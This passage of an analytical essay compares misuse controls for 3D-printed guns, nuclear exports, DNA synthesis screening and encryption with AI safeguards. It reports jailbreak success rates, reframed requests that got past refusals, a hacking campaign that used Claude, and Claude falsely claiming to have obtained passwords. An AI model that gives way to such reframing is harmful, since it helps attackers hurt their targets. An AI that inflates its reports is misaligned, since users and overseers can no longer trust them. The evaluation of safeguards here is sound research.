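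The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation but told Lieb that "it's not going to work", because criminals will find ways around it or print somewhere else. A supporter could answer that some criminals will do this but the curious 16-year-old won't. The evidence from medicine packs lends that reply some support, but someone who prints and assembles a gun is less likely to be acting on impulse.

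Other objections concern legitimate users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that print blocking is unfeasible and would damage competition, free expression and privacy. One of its directors told Lieb that harmless pipes and S-shaped wall hooks can look like gun parts, and that sending designs to an outside server to be checked could expose private work. If each of the world's more than 3 million 3D printers ran one job a week and the software wrongly blocked one legitimate job in a thousand, it would block about 3,000 legitimate jobs a week. Barros Farrar adds that once printers can screen designs, governments or companies may want to block other things, such as protest symbols or spare parts.

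The precedent of copiers that refuse to copy banknotes is weaker for 3D-printed guns than it seems, because central banks design their own notes and can add marks that machines recognise easily and that almost nothing else carries. People who design printable guns won't add such marks, so the printer has to identify gun parts by their shape, and a tube can be part of a gun or a bicycle pump.

Existing machines will also remain in use. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* notes that California's law requires nothing of people who already own a printer. If owners replace a fraction *r* of all printers each year, the share with the technology after *t* years is

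1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

With *r* = 0.15, only 39% of printers would have it after three years. People who want to make guns would also have good reason to keep an old printer.

### Updating a limit after it fails

How much damage a workaround does depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose that after each repair it takes people *d* days to find a new workaround, and that the company then takes *f* days to repair the restriction again. The workaround is available for a share

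*f* / (*d* + *f*)

of the time. If *d* is 60 and *f* is 5, that share is about 8%. If the company takes 60 days to respond, it is 50%. If it can't change the product after selling it, the first workaround to be published remains available for as long as people use the product.

Most of the devices above fall somewhere between these extremes. Nvidia and DJI could publish new software, but they depended on owners to install it. The people who most want to evade a restriction are the least likely to install an update, so one that reaches 95% of devices can still miss most misusers. New York's law lets the state keep adding gun designs to a library for manufacturers, but the additions will do little to restrict printers that never receive them.

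A company that runs an AI model on its own servers doesn't depend on users to install a fix. It can also see the requests that got past its restrictions, while Adobe couldn't see what people did with Photoshop at home. An open-weight model is closer to a device that has already been sold, and is worse in one respect, because people can copy an altered model for free and share it.

Central control isn't always enough to stop a workaround. The Department of Defense controlled every GPS satellite and changed the error continually, but the correction stations measured each new error as it arrived. A repair works only if it removes something the workaround depends on. For an AI model, blocking one phrase would be a poor repair if the same trick worked with a thousand others. The developer also has to find out about a workaround before repairing it, and somebody who keeps one private may use it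 for a long time.

A company can remove a restriction quickly, even though owners may be slow to accept a stronger one. DJI's blocks had survived years of modification by hobbyists when the company withdrew most of them by changing its own software. A restriction that a company can update centrally therefore lasts only as long as the company, or a government with power over it, wants to keep it.

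## Determined groups: nuclear, chemical and biological controls

Small medicine packs and banknote detectors work mainly on people with little skill or patience. A government that wants a nuclear weapon can spend decades and a billion dollars on it, and a rich cult can recruit its own chemists. A control can still prevent such groups from getting the weapon, delay them, or expose them by forcing them to do something that other people notice. But a weapons programme may also fail for reasons unrelated to controls, and that failure is easy to mistake for a benefit of controls.

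### How nuclear supplier controls work

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is usually getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes specialised plants. Exporting countries keep lists of the equipment and materials these plants need, and a company must get a government licence before exporting a listed item. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates these lists, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Some listed items have almost no other use, but others, such as precision machine tools, are dual-use, so officials must judge whether the stated buyer and purpose are genuine. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separately check the nuclear sites that countries declare.

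Abdul Qadeer Khan got round these controls for decades. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the type of uranium a bomb needs from the rest. He took what he had learned home to Pakistan and helped set up a purchasing network for its bomb programme. Later he sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Russell and Boureston (2012), in *Illicit Trafficking Challenges*, list middlemen in a dozen places, including members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group such as Germany, Japan and the United States. Governments can also help one another directly. At an event hosted by Carnegie (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig called states particularly worrying suppliers because they can undermine export controls.

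The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. These governments had known about Khan for years. An American diplomat quoted in the *Los Angeles Times*' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* found it shocking that Khan had spread nuclear knowledge while they were watching him. Knowing about the activity did little good until somebody acted on it, as with the tip about Anders Breivik's chemical purchase.

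### Whether the controls slowed anyone down

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the US State Department, thinks supplier controls are largely obsolete. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing became more than good enough to make a centrifuge. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

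Yet Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, say that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons over the previous 50 years depended heavily on foreign supplies.

Both claims can be true, because Kemp describes what states could do and Albright and colleagues describe what they did. A country that could make its own centrifuges may still prefer to buy parts because it is quicker. If controls make buying too difficult, the country can switch to making them. This substitution leaves everyone else worse off, because a secret plant that imports nothing is extremely hard to detect. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, reach a similar conclusion about weapons controls after the Cold War. They say that denying access "slowed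 but rarely stopped" determined states and groups, and also encouraged some of them to develop their own technology.

#### Why later programmes took longer

Nuclear programmes became slower. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) counts 17 serious attempts to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years on average. If the technology alone determined the result, the later attempts should have done better, because it was becoming easier to obtain.

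Hymans doubts that supplier controls explain the slowdown, because controls and inspections were feeble until the early 1990s, when it was already well under way. The IAEA and Western intelligence services didn't know about Iraq's huge programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. He blames bad management instead. In his account, the early programmes let scientists make the technical decisions, while many later ones had rulers who interfered constantly and promoted flatterers. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant from Khan in 1997, but inspectors who came to remove the equipment after 2003 found much of it still in its packing crates.

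Supplier controls failed in Libya, yet the country still made no real progress toward a bomb, which makes it harder to credit such controls with stopping nuclear programmes. But controls and bad management can also make each other worse. Hymans describes Iraq as dependent on unreliable and exploitative suppliers, and it would have had better ones if it could have bought openly. Kemp concedes that technical barriers can add to the problems of a state that runs research badly. Controls may therefore be most effective against groups that have money but are poorly organised.

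This evidence doesn't give a reliable estimate of the delay. The 17-year average comes from only three countries, and Iran's history shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's associates in 1987, but didn't enrich uranium in a linked set of centrifuges until 2006. Poor management, restricted supplies and a temporary suspension under diplomatic pressure may all have contributed to the 19-year gap.

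### Aum Shinrikyo and the difficulty of the work itself

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and members with scientific degrees. *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), by Richard Danzig and colleagues, draws on interviews with several of those responsible. The cult tried biological weapons first, releasing what it believed to be botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, with no known deaths. Its anthrax turned out to be a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

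Aum Shinrikyo did better with chemical weapons, though much worse than it had planned. Its plant for making sarin by the tonne never worked properly, but a smaller quantity killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. In March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made an impure batch and used it in the Tokyo subway. The newspaper report therefore probably reduced the number of deaths, although the police moved too late to prevent the attack.

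Controls on materials had little to do with these failures. The cult bought chemicals through companies it owned, and Japan didn't ban the production of sarin until after the subway attack. The Aum Shinrikyo case shows how much difficulty remains even when a group has the money, the materials and several years to work.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues that a lack of hands-on skill and good organisation has limited biological weapons more than a lack of access to materials or published science. Much laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can rarely write it down. One of her main examples is a Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. It received detailed instructions for a weapon that another Soviet plant had already made, but still needed experienced staff from that plant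 and several years of work to produce it. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because people who can't discuss a failed experiment with colleagues are slow to find out what went wrong.

The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 fit the same pattern. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them, and he had worked with anthrax for years. Controls that depend on attackers lacking the necessary skills don't stop people who already have them.

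#### Controls on materials and on information

If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, leaked documents and black-market purchases are less dangerous than they look, so blocking them prevents less harm. That counts against the strict view that one gap is enough. The same argument also implies that a control can do some good even when a group evades it, because evasion requires secrecy, and secrecy damages the group's research.

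Her argument applies less clearly to AI. Unlike a manual, an AI model can answer questions and suggest why an experiment failed, which is part of what the experienced staff did at Stepnogorsk. A model that scores well on virology tests still can't give a group manual skill or a competent leader, and trials in which novices work with AI in a laboratory measure uplift better than those tests do. But if groups mainly lack advice, restricting a model's help with practical problems would be more useful than stopping it from reciting textbook facts.

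### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. The order is a convenient point for a control because a person who has only a digital design needs someone to make the DNA. The DNA is far from a finished weapon. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* says ordering it can help with one of the two major steps in recreating a known pathogen.

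A company that screens DNA orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Jason Gammack, who runs such a company, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Many companies voluntarily follow a common protocol, but he complains that competitors can win orders by skipping the checks. He has a commercial interest in binding them to the same rules, though that doesn't make the problem less real. About 34% of the world's providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so American rules alone would leave customers many alternatives.

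#### What tests of screening found

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues tested the screening system with the FBI's knowledge. They ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 providers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had sent them. No law forbade the sales, and turning the fragments into a virus would still have taken considerable skill. But the screening did very poorly at catching a buyer who was trying to avoid notice.

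Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported a second test in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, so that the sequences changed but the proteins might still work. They ran more than 70,000 of these variants through four screening programs, and some of the programs missed a large share. They privately told the programs' makers about the gaps and helped them develop a fix. Afterwards the programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

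Nobody made the proteins, so "most likely to work" is a computer's prediction. The remaining 3% could be enough for someone who keeps trying, though companies can investigate the customer behind each order that a program flags. More encouragingly, researchers found the weakness and helped to fix it before anyone is known to have used it, although the repair reached only the companies that screen orders.

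#### The rules in late 2026

The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that a May 2025 presidential order directed agencies to revise or replace the 2024 rules. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says this left the future of screening uncertain.

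The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, as Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"). Federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, so it should apply fully by October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must oversee it without enough extra money.

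The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding or machines that laboratories already own. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that only Congress can close the first gap. Senators introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require every American provider to screen. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for such a law in June, but Congress hasn't passed one.

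The experts Wang quotes mostly welcome the policy as a first step. Esvelt expects it to make misuse harder but thinks a patient buyer could exploit some of its wording. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering new DNA, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about foreign suppliers, saying they may adopt American standards to keep American customers.

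Better technical standards are also hard to apply. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that from 13 October providers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. As of 2 October, the government hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to do that.

The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that a bad actor shouldn't be able to tell easily which companies might let an order through. A rough calculation shows why. If 80% of companies screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order, screening would stop 72% of dangerous orders sent to randomly chosen companies (0.8 × 0.9), but none sent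 to companies that the buyer knows don't screen. Incomplete coverage can therefore work quite well, but only against buyers who have to guess which companies screen.

### Encryption that nobody could keep at home

In the early 1990s the US government controlled the export of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It had put the technology in the same legal category as tanks and missiles in 1954, and wanted to keep foreign communications readable. Ordinary software for export could generally use keys of only 40 bits. Trying every key of length *n* takes up to

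2*ⁿ*

attempts, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and each extra bit doubles the work. In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computer time to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

By then, stronger encryption was already available abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991, and people copied it around the world over the internet. Activists also printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. Foreign companies wrote their own products, and by 1999 a George Washington University survey had found 805 of them in 35 countries. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 2000 the US government removed most of the restrictions on ordinary commercial and open-source encryption.

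The control had some effect before it collapsed. The National Research Council judged in 1996 that it had helped to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, because most people used whatever came with popular American software. But banks and shoppers relied on the same products, so the control weakened their security. In 2015, long after the rules had gone, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength encryption, which exposed their visitors to attack.

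Khan's customers needed factories, suppliers and trained staff even after they had the designs, whereas Zimmermann's users needed only a copy of his encryption program. Gallagher and colleagues draw the same distinction, and expect attempts to deny access to fail when a technology consists almost entirely of software. Open-weight AI models resemble encryption software in this respect.

### Preventing, delaying and exposing

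The evidence that controls prevent states from building these weapons is the weakest. Some programmes, such as Libya's, failed even though they smuggled successfully, and it is hard to name a determined state that failed only because it couldn't buy what it needed. The evidence that controls delay programmes is better, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many years they add.

The most visible effect of controls is that they expose secret programmes and the people who try to supply them. Russell and Boureston cite more than 250 American cases in five years of people conspiring to buy high-tech goods for foreign military programmes. Albright and colleagues recommend that governments keep watch lists of key goods, since a suspicious combination of orders can reveal a secret programme even when each order looks innocent. But other sources uncovered some of the largest violations. In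 *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) credit an Iranian opposition group with revealing Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors with revealing the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Delay and exposure also reinforce each other, because a slower programme gives informants and investigators more time. Suppose that somebody exposes and stops a programme with probability *q* in any given year. The chance that this happens within *T* years is

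1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵀ*.

With *q* = 0.05, the probability is about 30% for a programme that needs seven years and 58% for one that needs 17. Hymans's earlier and later successful programmes took these times on average, but controls may account for only a small part of the ten-year difference. The value of *q* is invented, and the calculation assumes that governments act on what they learn, which they were slow to do with Khan.

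Seventeen nuclear programmes and one well-studied cult are too few to measure any of these effects precisely, and the most useful cases are missing. There may be no record of a ruler who decided a bomb was too difficult to pursue, or of a small group that gave up after a company refused its order. If controls discourage many people at that stage, the known cases make controls look weaker than they are, because only the most determined groups get far enough to be studied. Undetected weapons programmes that succeeded would bias the record the other way, since a secret stockpile of a biological weapon could exist for years without anyone counting it as a failure of controls.

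## How AI safeguards hold in tests and in recorded misuse

A tester can send an AI model thousands of dangerous requests in a week, so there is far more data on AI safeguards than on nuclear export controls. Tests show fairly well how often a safeguard holds, but not how many real misusers give up when blocked or what the others do next. Evidence on those questions comes from developers' reports on the misuse they caught, from criminal cases, and from the restrictions that Elon Musk's company xAI placed on its image generator in January 2026.

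### Single requests

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tries to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet, piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026. It sent requests covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single message, with no jailbreak and no second try, so the pilot measured what someone could get with almost no effort.

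The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find.

The average depends on which models the testers chose. Of the 27, 23 were open-weight, and other people had already stripped the safeguards from two of them. If every model received the same number of requests, the remaining 25 refused about 61% of the time, not much better than the average for all 27. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so closed models did not always do better than open-weight ones.

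Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running operations autonomously. Developers seem to have focused on the requests they expected. Someone who can't get bomb instructions may still get help with other parts of an attack.

These results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a misuser can leave out whatever makes a request harmful. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the testers changed only the stated purpose. They still didn't comply with most requests, so the subject of a request had some effect whatever reason the user gave. Some of the increase is desirable, because a model that helped genuine researchers no more often than self-declared terrorists would wrongly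 refuse many legitimate requests.

### Repeated attempts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, concludes that safeguards don't reliably prevent harm and that there is limited evidence on how well they work in the real world. An earlier update from the same project, summarised in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, reported that attackers succeeded about 50% of the time when they had ten attempts.

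If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% chance of success in ten attempts implies a chance of about 6.7% in each. The same safeguard would then hold 93% of the time in a test that allowed one attempt, and fail 99.9% of the time against someone who tried a hundred times, so a developer and a critic could easily quote very different figures for the same product. Real attempts aren't independent, though, since some requests will fail however often a person repeats them.

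Developers hope that layering safeguards will make up for the weakness of each one. The Indian Express quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". Help Net Security mentions tests in which layered protections failed because the attackers had prepared for each layer in turn. Layers may therefore fail independently only when attackers are guessing rather than working from a study of every layer.

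### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute records how long its specialists take to defeat a safeguard. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The specialists found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. It took them 10 minutes on the older system, because they could use a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours on the newer one, because they had to develop their own jailbreak.

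This is a roughly fortyfold increase, but seven hours isn't long for someone planning a biological attack. The jailbreak also has to be found only once, so for someone who then asked 200 questions, the search would average about two minutes per question. Across the systems it tested, the institute found that such jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

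Most misusers would need longer. The institute expects a novice to take far more than seven hours, and its specialists have advantages that no outsider has. When they worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards, they had unreleased prototypes and versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and they could see the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off some of its enforcement while they worked. A misuser would start without this information and might lose his account. But the institute has only one team, and far more people try to jailbreak a popular model. Only one of them needs to succeed and publish the method.

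Progress has been uneven. The AI Security Institute found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and that a model was often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. The Indian Express reports that in 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their prompts for misinformation worked every time on models from Meta and DeepSeek, and their attacks worked more than 80% of the time on models from Google and OpenAI.

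A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In the institute's comparison, models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared models from four developers. According to its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 for two developers' models and would probably cost more than $14,000 for the other two.

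#### Two results for one model

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that held up against FAR.AI's attacks. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, while its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%.

The most likely explanation is that the two organisations tested different things. OpenAI reports its percentages in a description of how it trained the model to refuse, whereas FAR.AI also tested the safeguards around the model. They also used different attacks. A model that often fails to refuse can still be hard to misuse if a classifier catches its harmful answers. So a refusal rate may not measure how well the product resists jailbreaks, let alone how much harm it prevents.

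If we treat the percentages as one person's chance of success on each attempt, that person would need two or three attempts on average to get past Sol's safeguards (1 ÷ 0.41) and about 12 to get past Astra's (1 ÷ 0.085). The extra attempts might take 15 minutes. They are a small obstacle if nobody is monitoring the account, but a larger one if each refusal makes a ban more likely.

### What developers caught

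Developers publish reports on misuse of their products, and some describe safeguards that worked. In January 2025 Google's threat intelligence group reported that a few hackers had tried to get past the safeguards on its Gemini model with jailbreaks they found online. They made little effort to adapt the jailbreaks and failed, as the friction view would predict. In November 2025 the same group described a hacker linked to China who was refused by Gemini but got help after giving a different reason for asking, much as the testers did in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot.

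The best-known failure is a spying campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The Indian Express reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. They got past Claude's training to refuse by disguising what they were doing, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually exposed them. By Anthropic's account, it noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days tracing its extent, while banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. The hackers had already got into a few of their targets.

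Anthropic said when it noticed the campaign but not when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can work out how long detection took. That delay matters a great deal with espionage, because a ban can't retrieve stolen files. Monitoring would be more useful against a slower project, such as developing a weapon, where ten days of access might achieve very little.

The hackers also had trouble unrelated to safeguards. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Controls don't deserve credit for every difficulty a misuser runs into, as Libya's unopened centrifuge crates also showed.

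Other campaigns did more damage before anyone stopped them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that were misusing its models since February 2024. That number could rise because misuse is growing or because OpenAI is looking harder or using better methods, and it leaves out any misuse OpenAI failed to notice.

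#### Plots and attacks

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which somebody used AI as an operational assistant. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. It is probably incomplete and out of date, since many cases become public only when police arrest someone or prosecutors bring charges, often months or years later.

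But the 70 deaths don't measure the harm AI caused. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained public information and warnings. If he could have found the same facts with a search engine in a few hours, ChatGPT saved him only that time, and a perfect safeguard might have changed nothing. To calculate how many of the deaths better safeguards could have prevented, researchers would have to know what each attacker could have done without AI.

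The list weakens the argument that AI gives would-be attackers nothing they value, since they would then have little reason to keep using it. It also counts against the idea that small obstacles discourage nearly everyone, though it can't include the people they discouraged completely.

### What a ban achieves

Refusals and bans make each other more effective. Let *s* again be the chance that a single request gets through, and let *m* be the chance that a refused request leads the developer to ban the account. A misuser keeps asking until one of these things happens. The chance that he gets help before he loses the account is

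*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*).

If each refusal has a 20% chance of leading to a ban (*m* = 0.2), a user who keeps asking has a 78% chance of getting an answer before he is banned when the model refuses 59% of requests, and a 32% chance when it refuses 91.5%. Without bans, the chance would be 100% for both models, because he could keep asking indefinitely. The value of *m* is invented, and the formula assumes that every request is equally likely to be refused.

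A ban is much less effective if the user can open a new account. If he uses three accounts one after another, his chance of success against the stronger model rises from 32% to about 69% (1 − 0.68³). The benefit of a ban therefore depends partly on how hard it is to open another account, which is unrelated to the AI model. OpenAI says it refuses a broader range of risky hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and looks for abuse across a user's separate conversations. Both measures depend on OpenAI recognising that the requests come from the same person.

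Monitoring also has limits. The Indian Express reports that companies have to watch an enormous amount of activity worldwide while trying not to shut out legitimate users. AI companies also lack the kind of customer complaints that help banks identify fraudulent transfers, because people who are hacked don't write to tell an AI company that its model was used against them.

#### When nobody tells the police

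In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, in June 2025, because of messages about violence. It considered telling the police but didn't, because it decided that the messages didn't point to an imminent attack. It later found that the shooter had opened a second account. The ban therefore neither kept the shooter off ChatGPT nor alerted anyone who could have intervened, though it's impossible to know whether the police would have prevented the attack.

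A Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2026 suggests that the decision not to report wasn't unusual. According to The Yeshiva World, the investigation found that OpenAI had suspended accounts for suspected attempts at misuse without always reporting the users to law enforcement, and that no clear US federal rule requires AI companies to report suspicious prompts about terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, European shops must report suspicious purchases of explosives ingredients within 24 hours.

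Reporting every banned account to the police wouldn't solve this, because most people who type violent things into a chatbot are probably writing fiction, joking, or briefly angry, and the police would have to sort through all of them. But after a ban, the developer can no longer observe the user. If he is planning an attack, the ban may do little more than make him switch to another service.

### Grok before and after the restrictions

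The closest thing to a natural experiment involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users of the social network X, which has the same owner, could reply to a photo and ask Grok to alter it. In December 2025, more and more of them asked it to undress people in photos.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, describes a sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January. In 53% of them, people wore minimal clothing, and most of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18. Plain requests were enough, so users didn't need any workaround.

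The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or around 270,000 a day. The estimate includes about 23,000 images of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced further measures to stop Grok from undressing real people (Mahima Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). AI Forensics found that by 13–14 January the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%.

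#### How large the fall was

How far the number of images showing minimal clothing fell depends on the total number of images as well as the share. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Out of every 100 images before the change, 53 showed minimal clothing. If verified users made as many images as before and nobody else subscribed, there would be only 22 images afterwards, and no more than about two would show minimal clothing, a fall of at least 96%. If enough people subscribed to keep the total at 100, up to ten would show it, a fall of at least 81%.

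The subscription requirement can't explain all of this. If paying users had kept making the same kinds of requests, the number of images would have dropped, but about half would still have shown minimal clothing. Something else must have changed by 13 January. AI Forensics thinks xAI had added some safeguards, which is plausible because X announced new measures the next day.

Other explanations are possible, though. Musk had warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. Some users may have been scared off, especially if they now had to pay with a card in their own name. Interest may also have been fading already, since Firstpost reports an analysis in which use of the feature peaked on 2 January, a week before the first restriction.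 With only one sample before the change and one after it, researchers can't project the earlier trend forward as they did with paracetamol deaths.

The measure is also rough. It counts pictures of people in bikinis, including some that nobody would object to, and misses other kinds of abuse, such as editing out a Muslim woman's hijab. Still, a drop this large in under two weeks is hard to attribute to boredom alone. The episode is the best available evidence that a restriction on an AI product reduced real misuse.

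#### What the restriction didn't reach

AI Forensics found much more graphic material, including videos of sexual acts, on Grok's own website and app than on X. On 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. In early February OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) noted that Reuters reporters had still obtained such images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the problem lasted well beyond that.

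These reports show that the safeguards had gaps, but not how many people exploited those gaps. Nobody has published counts for the website and app from before and after the change, so the number of users who switched to them from X is unknown.

The harm per image may also have changed. On X, 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies to other people's posts, so the victim and her followers were likely to see the result. An image made in a private app may be more explicit but reach fewer people, or nobody. So *k* in the formula for total harm is probably below 1 for harassment, but it could be above 1 for blackmail.

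The restriction on new images also did not remove existing ones. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the researchers' sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people with the image's direct URL could still open it.

#### Comparing Grok with other image tools

*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a group that investigates online abuse, compares Grok with image tools that already had basic safeguards. ChatGPT filters unsafe requests, and Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit images. Neither had been abused nearly as visibly as Grok, and the Centre takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards can work.

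The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the filters. Grok posted its images in public, where researchers could count them, while images from other tools reach the public only if users share them. The public audience also attracted people to Grok. Still, the fall in such images on X after the restrictions also supports the conclusion that filters reduce misuse.

The Centre also found that a small number of prolific posters produced a substantial share of the abuse. If misuse is that concentrated, banning a few people could prevent a lot of it, unless they open new accounts. Bans are less promising against terrorism, where one person may send a handful of suspicious messages and then act.

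### Who is missing from the records

Threat reports are a poor guide to how often safeguards succeed. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model. After a refusal, 600 give up and 250 get equally useful help elsewhere. The other 150 get past the safeguards, and the developer catches 30 of them. Its report describes only those 30, for whom the refusals failed. The refusals prevented 60% of the harm, but a reader of the report would reasonably conclude that they are useless.

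If the 600 who gave up had instead been only curious, and would never have hurt anyone, the refusals would have prevented nothing, but the report and the refusal rate would be the same. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from its data, because someone who closes the chat window leaves no record of what he does next.

Records of AI misuse are incomplete in the same way as interviews with only the overdose patients who reached hospital. Doctors could at least count deaths across the whole country, but each AI developer sees only its own users. OpenAI cannot tell whether a person who stops using ChatGPT has given up or moved to Gemini.

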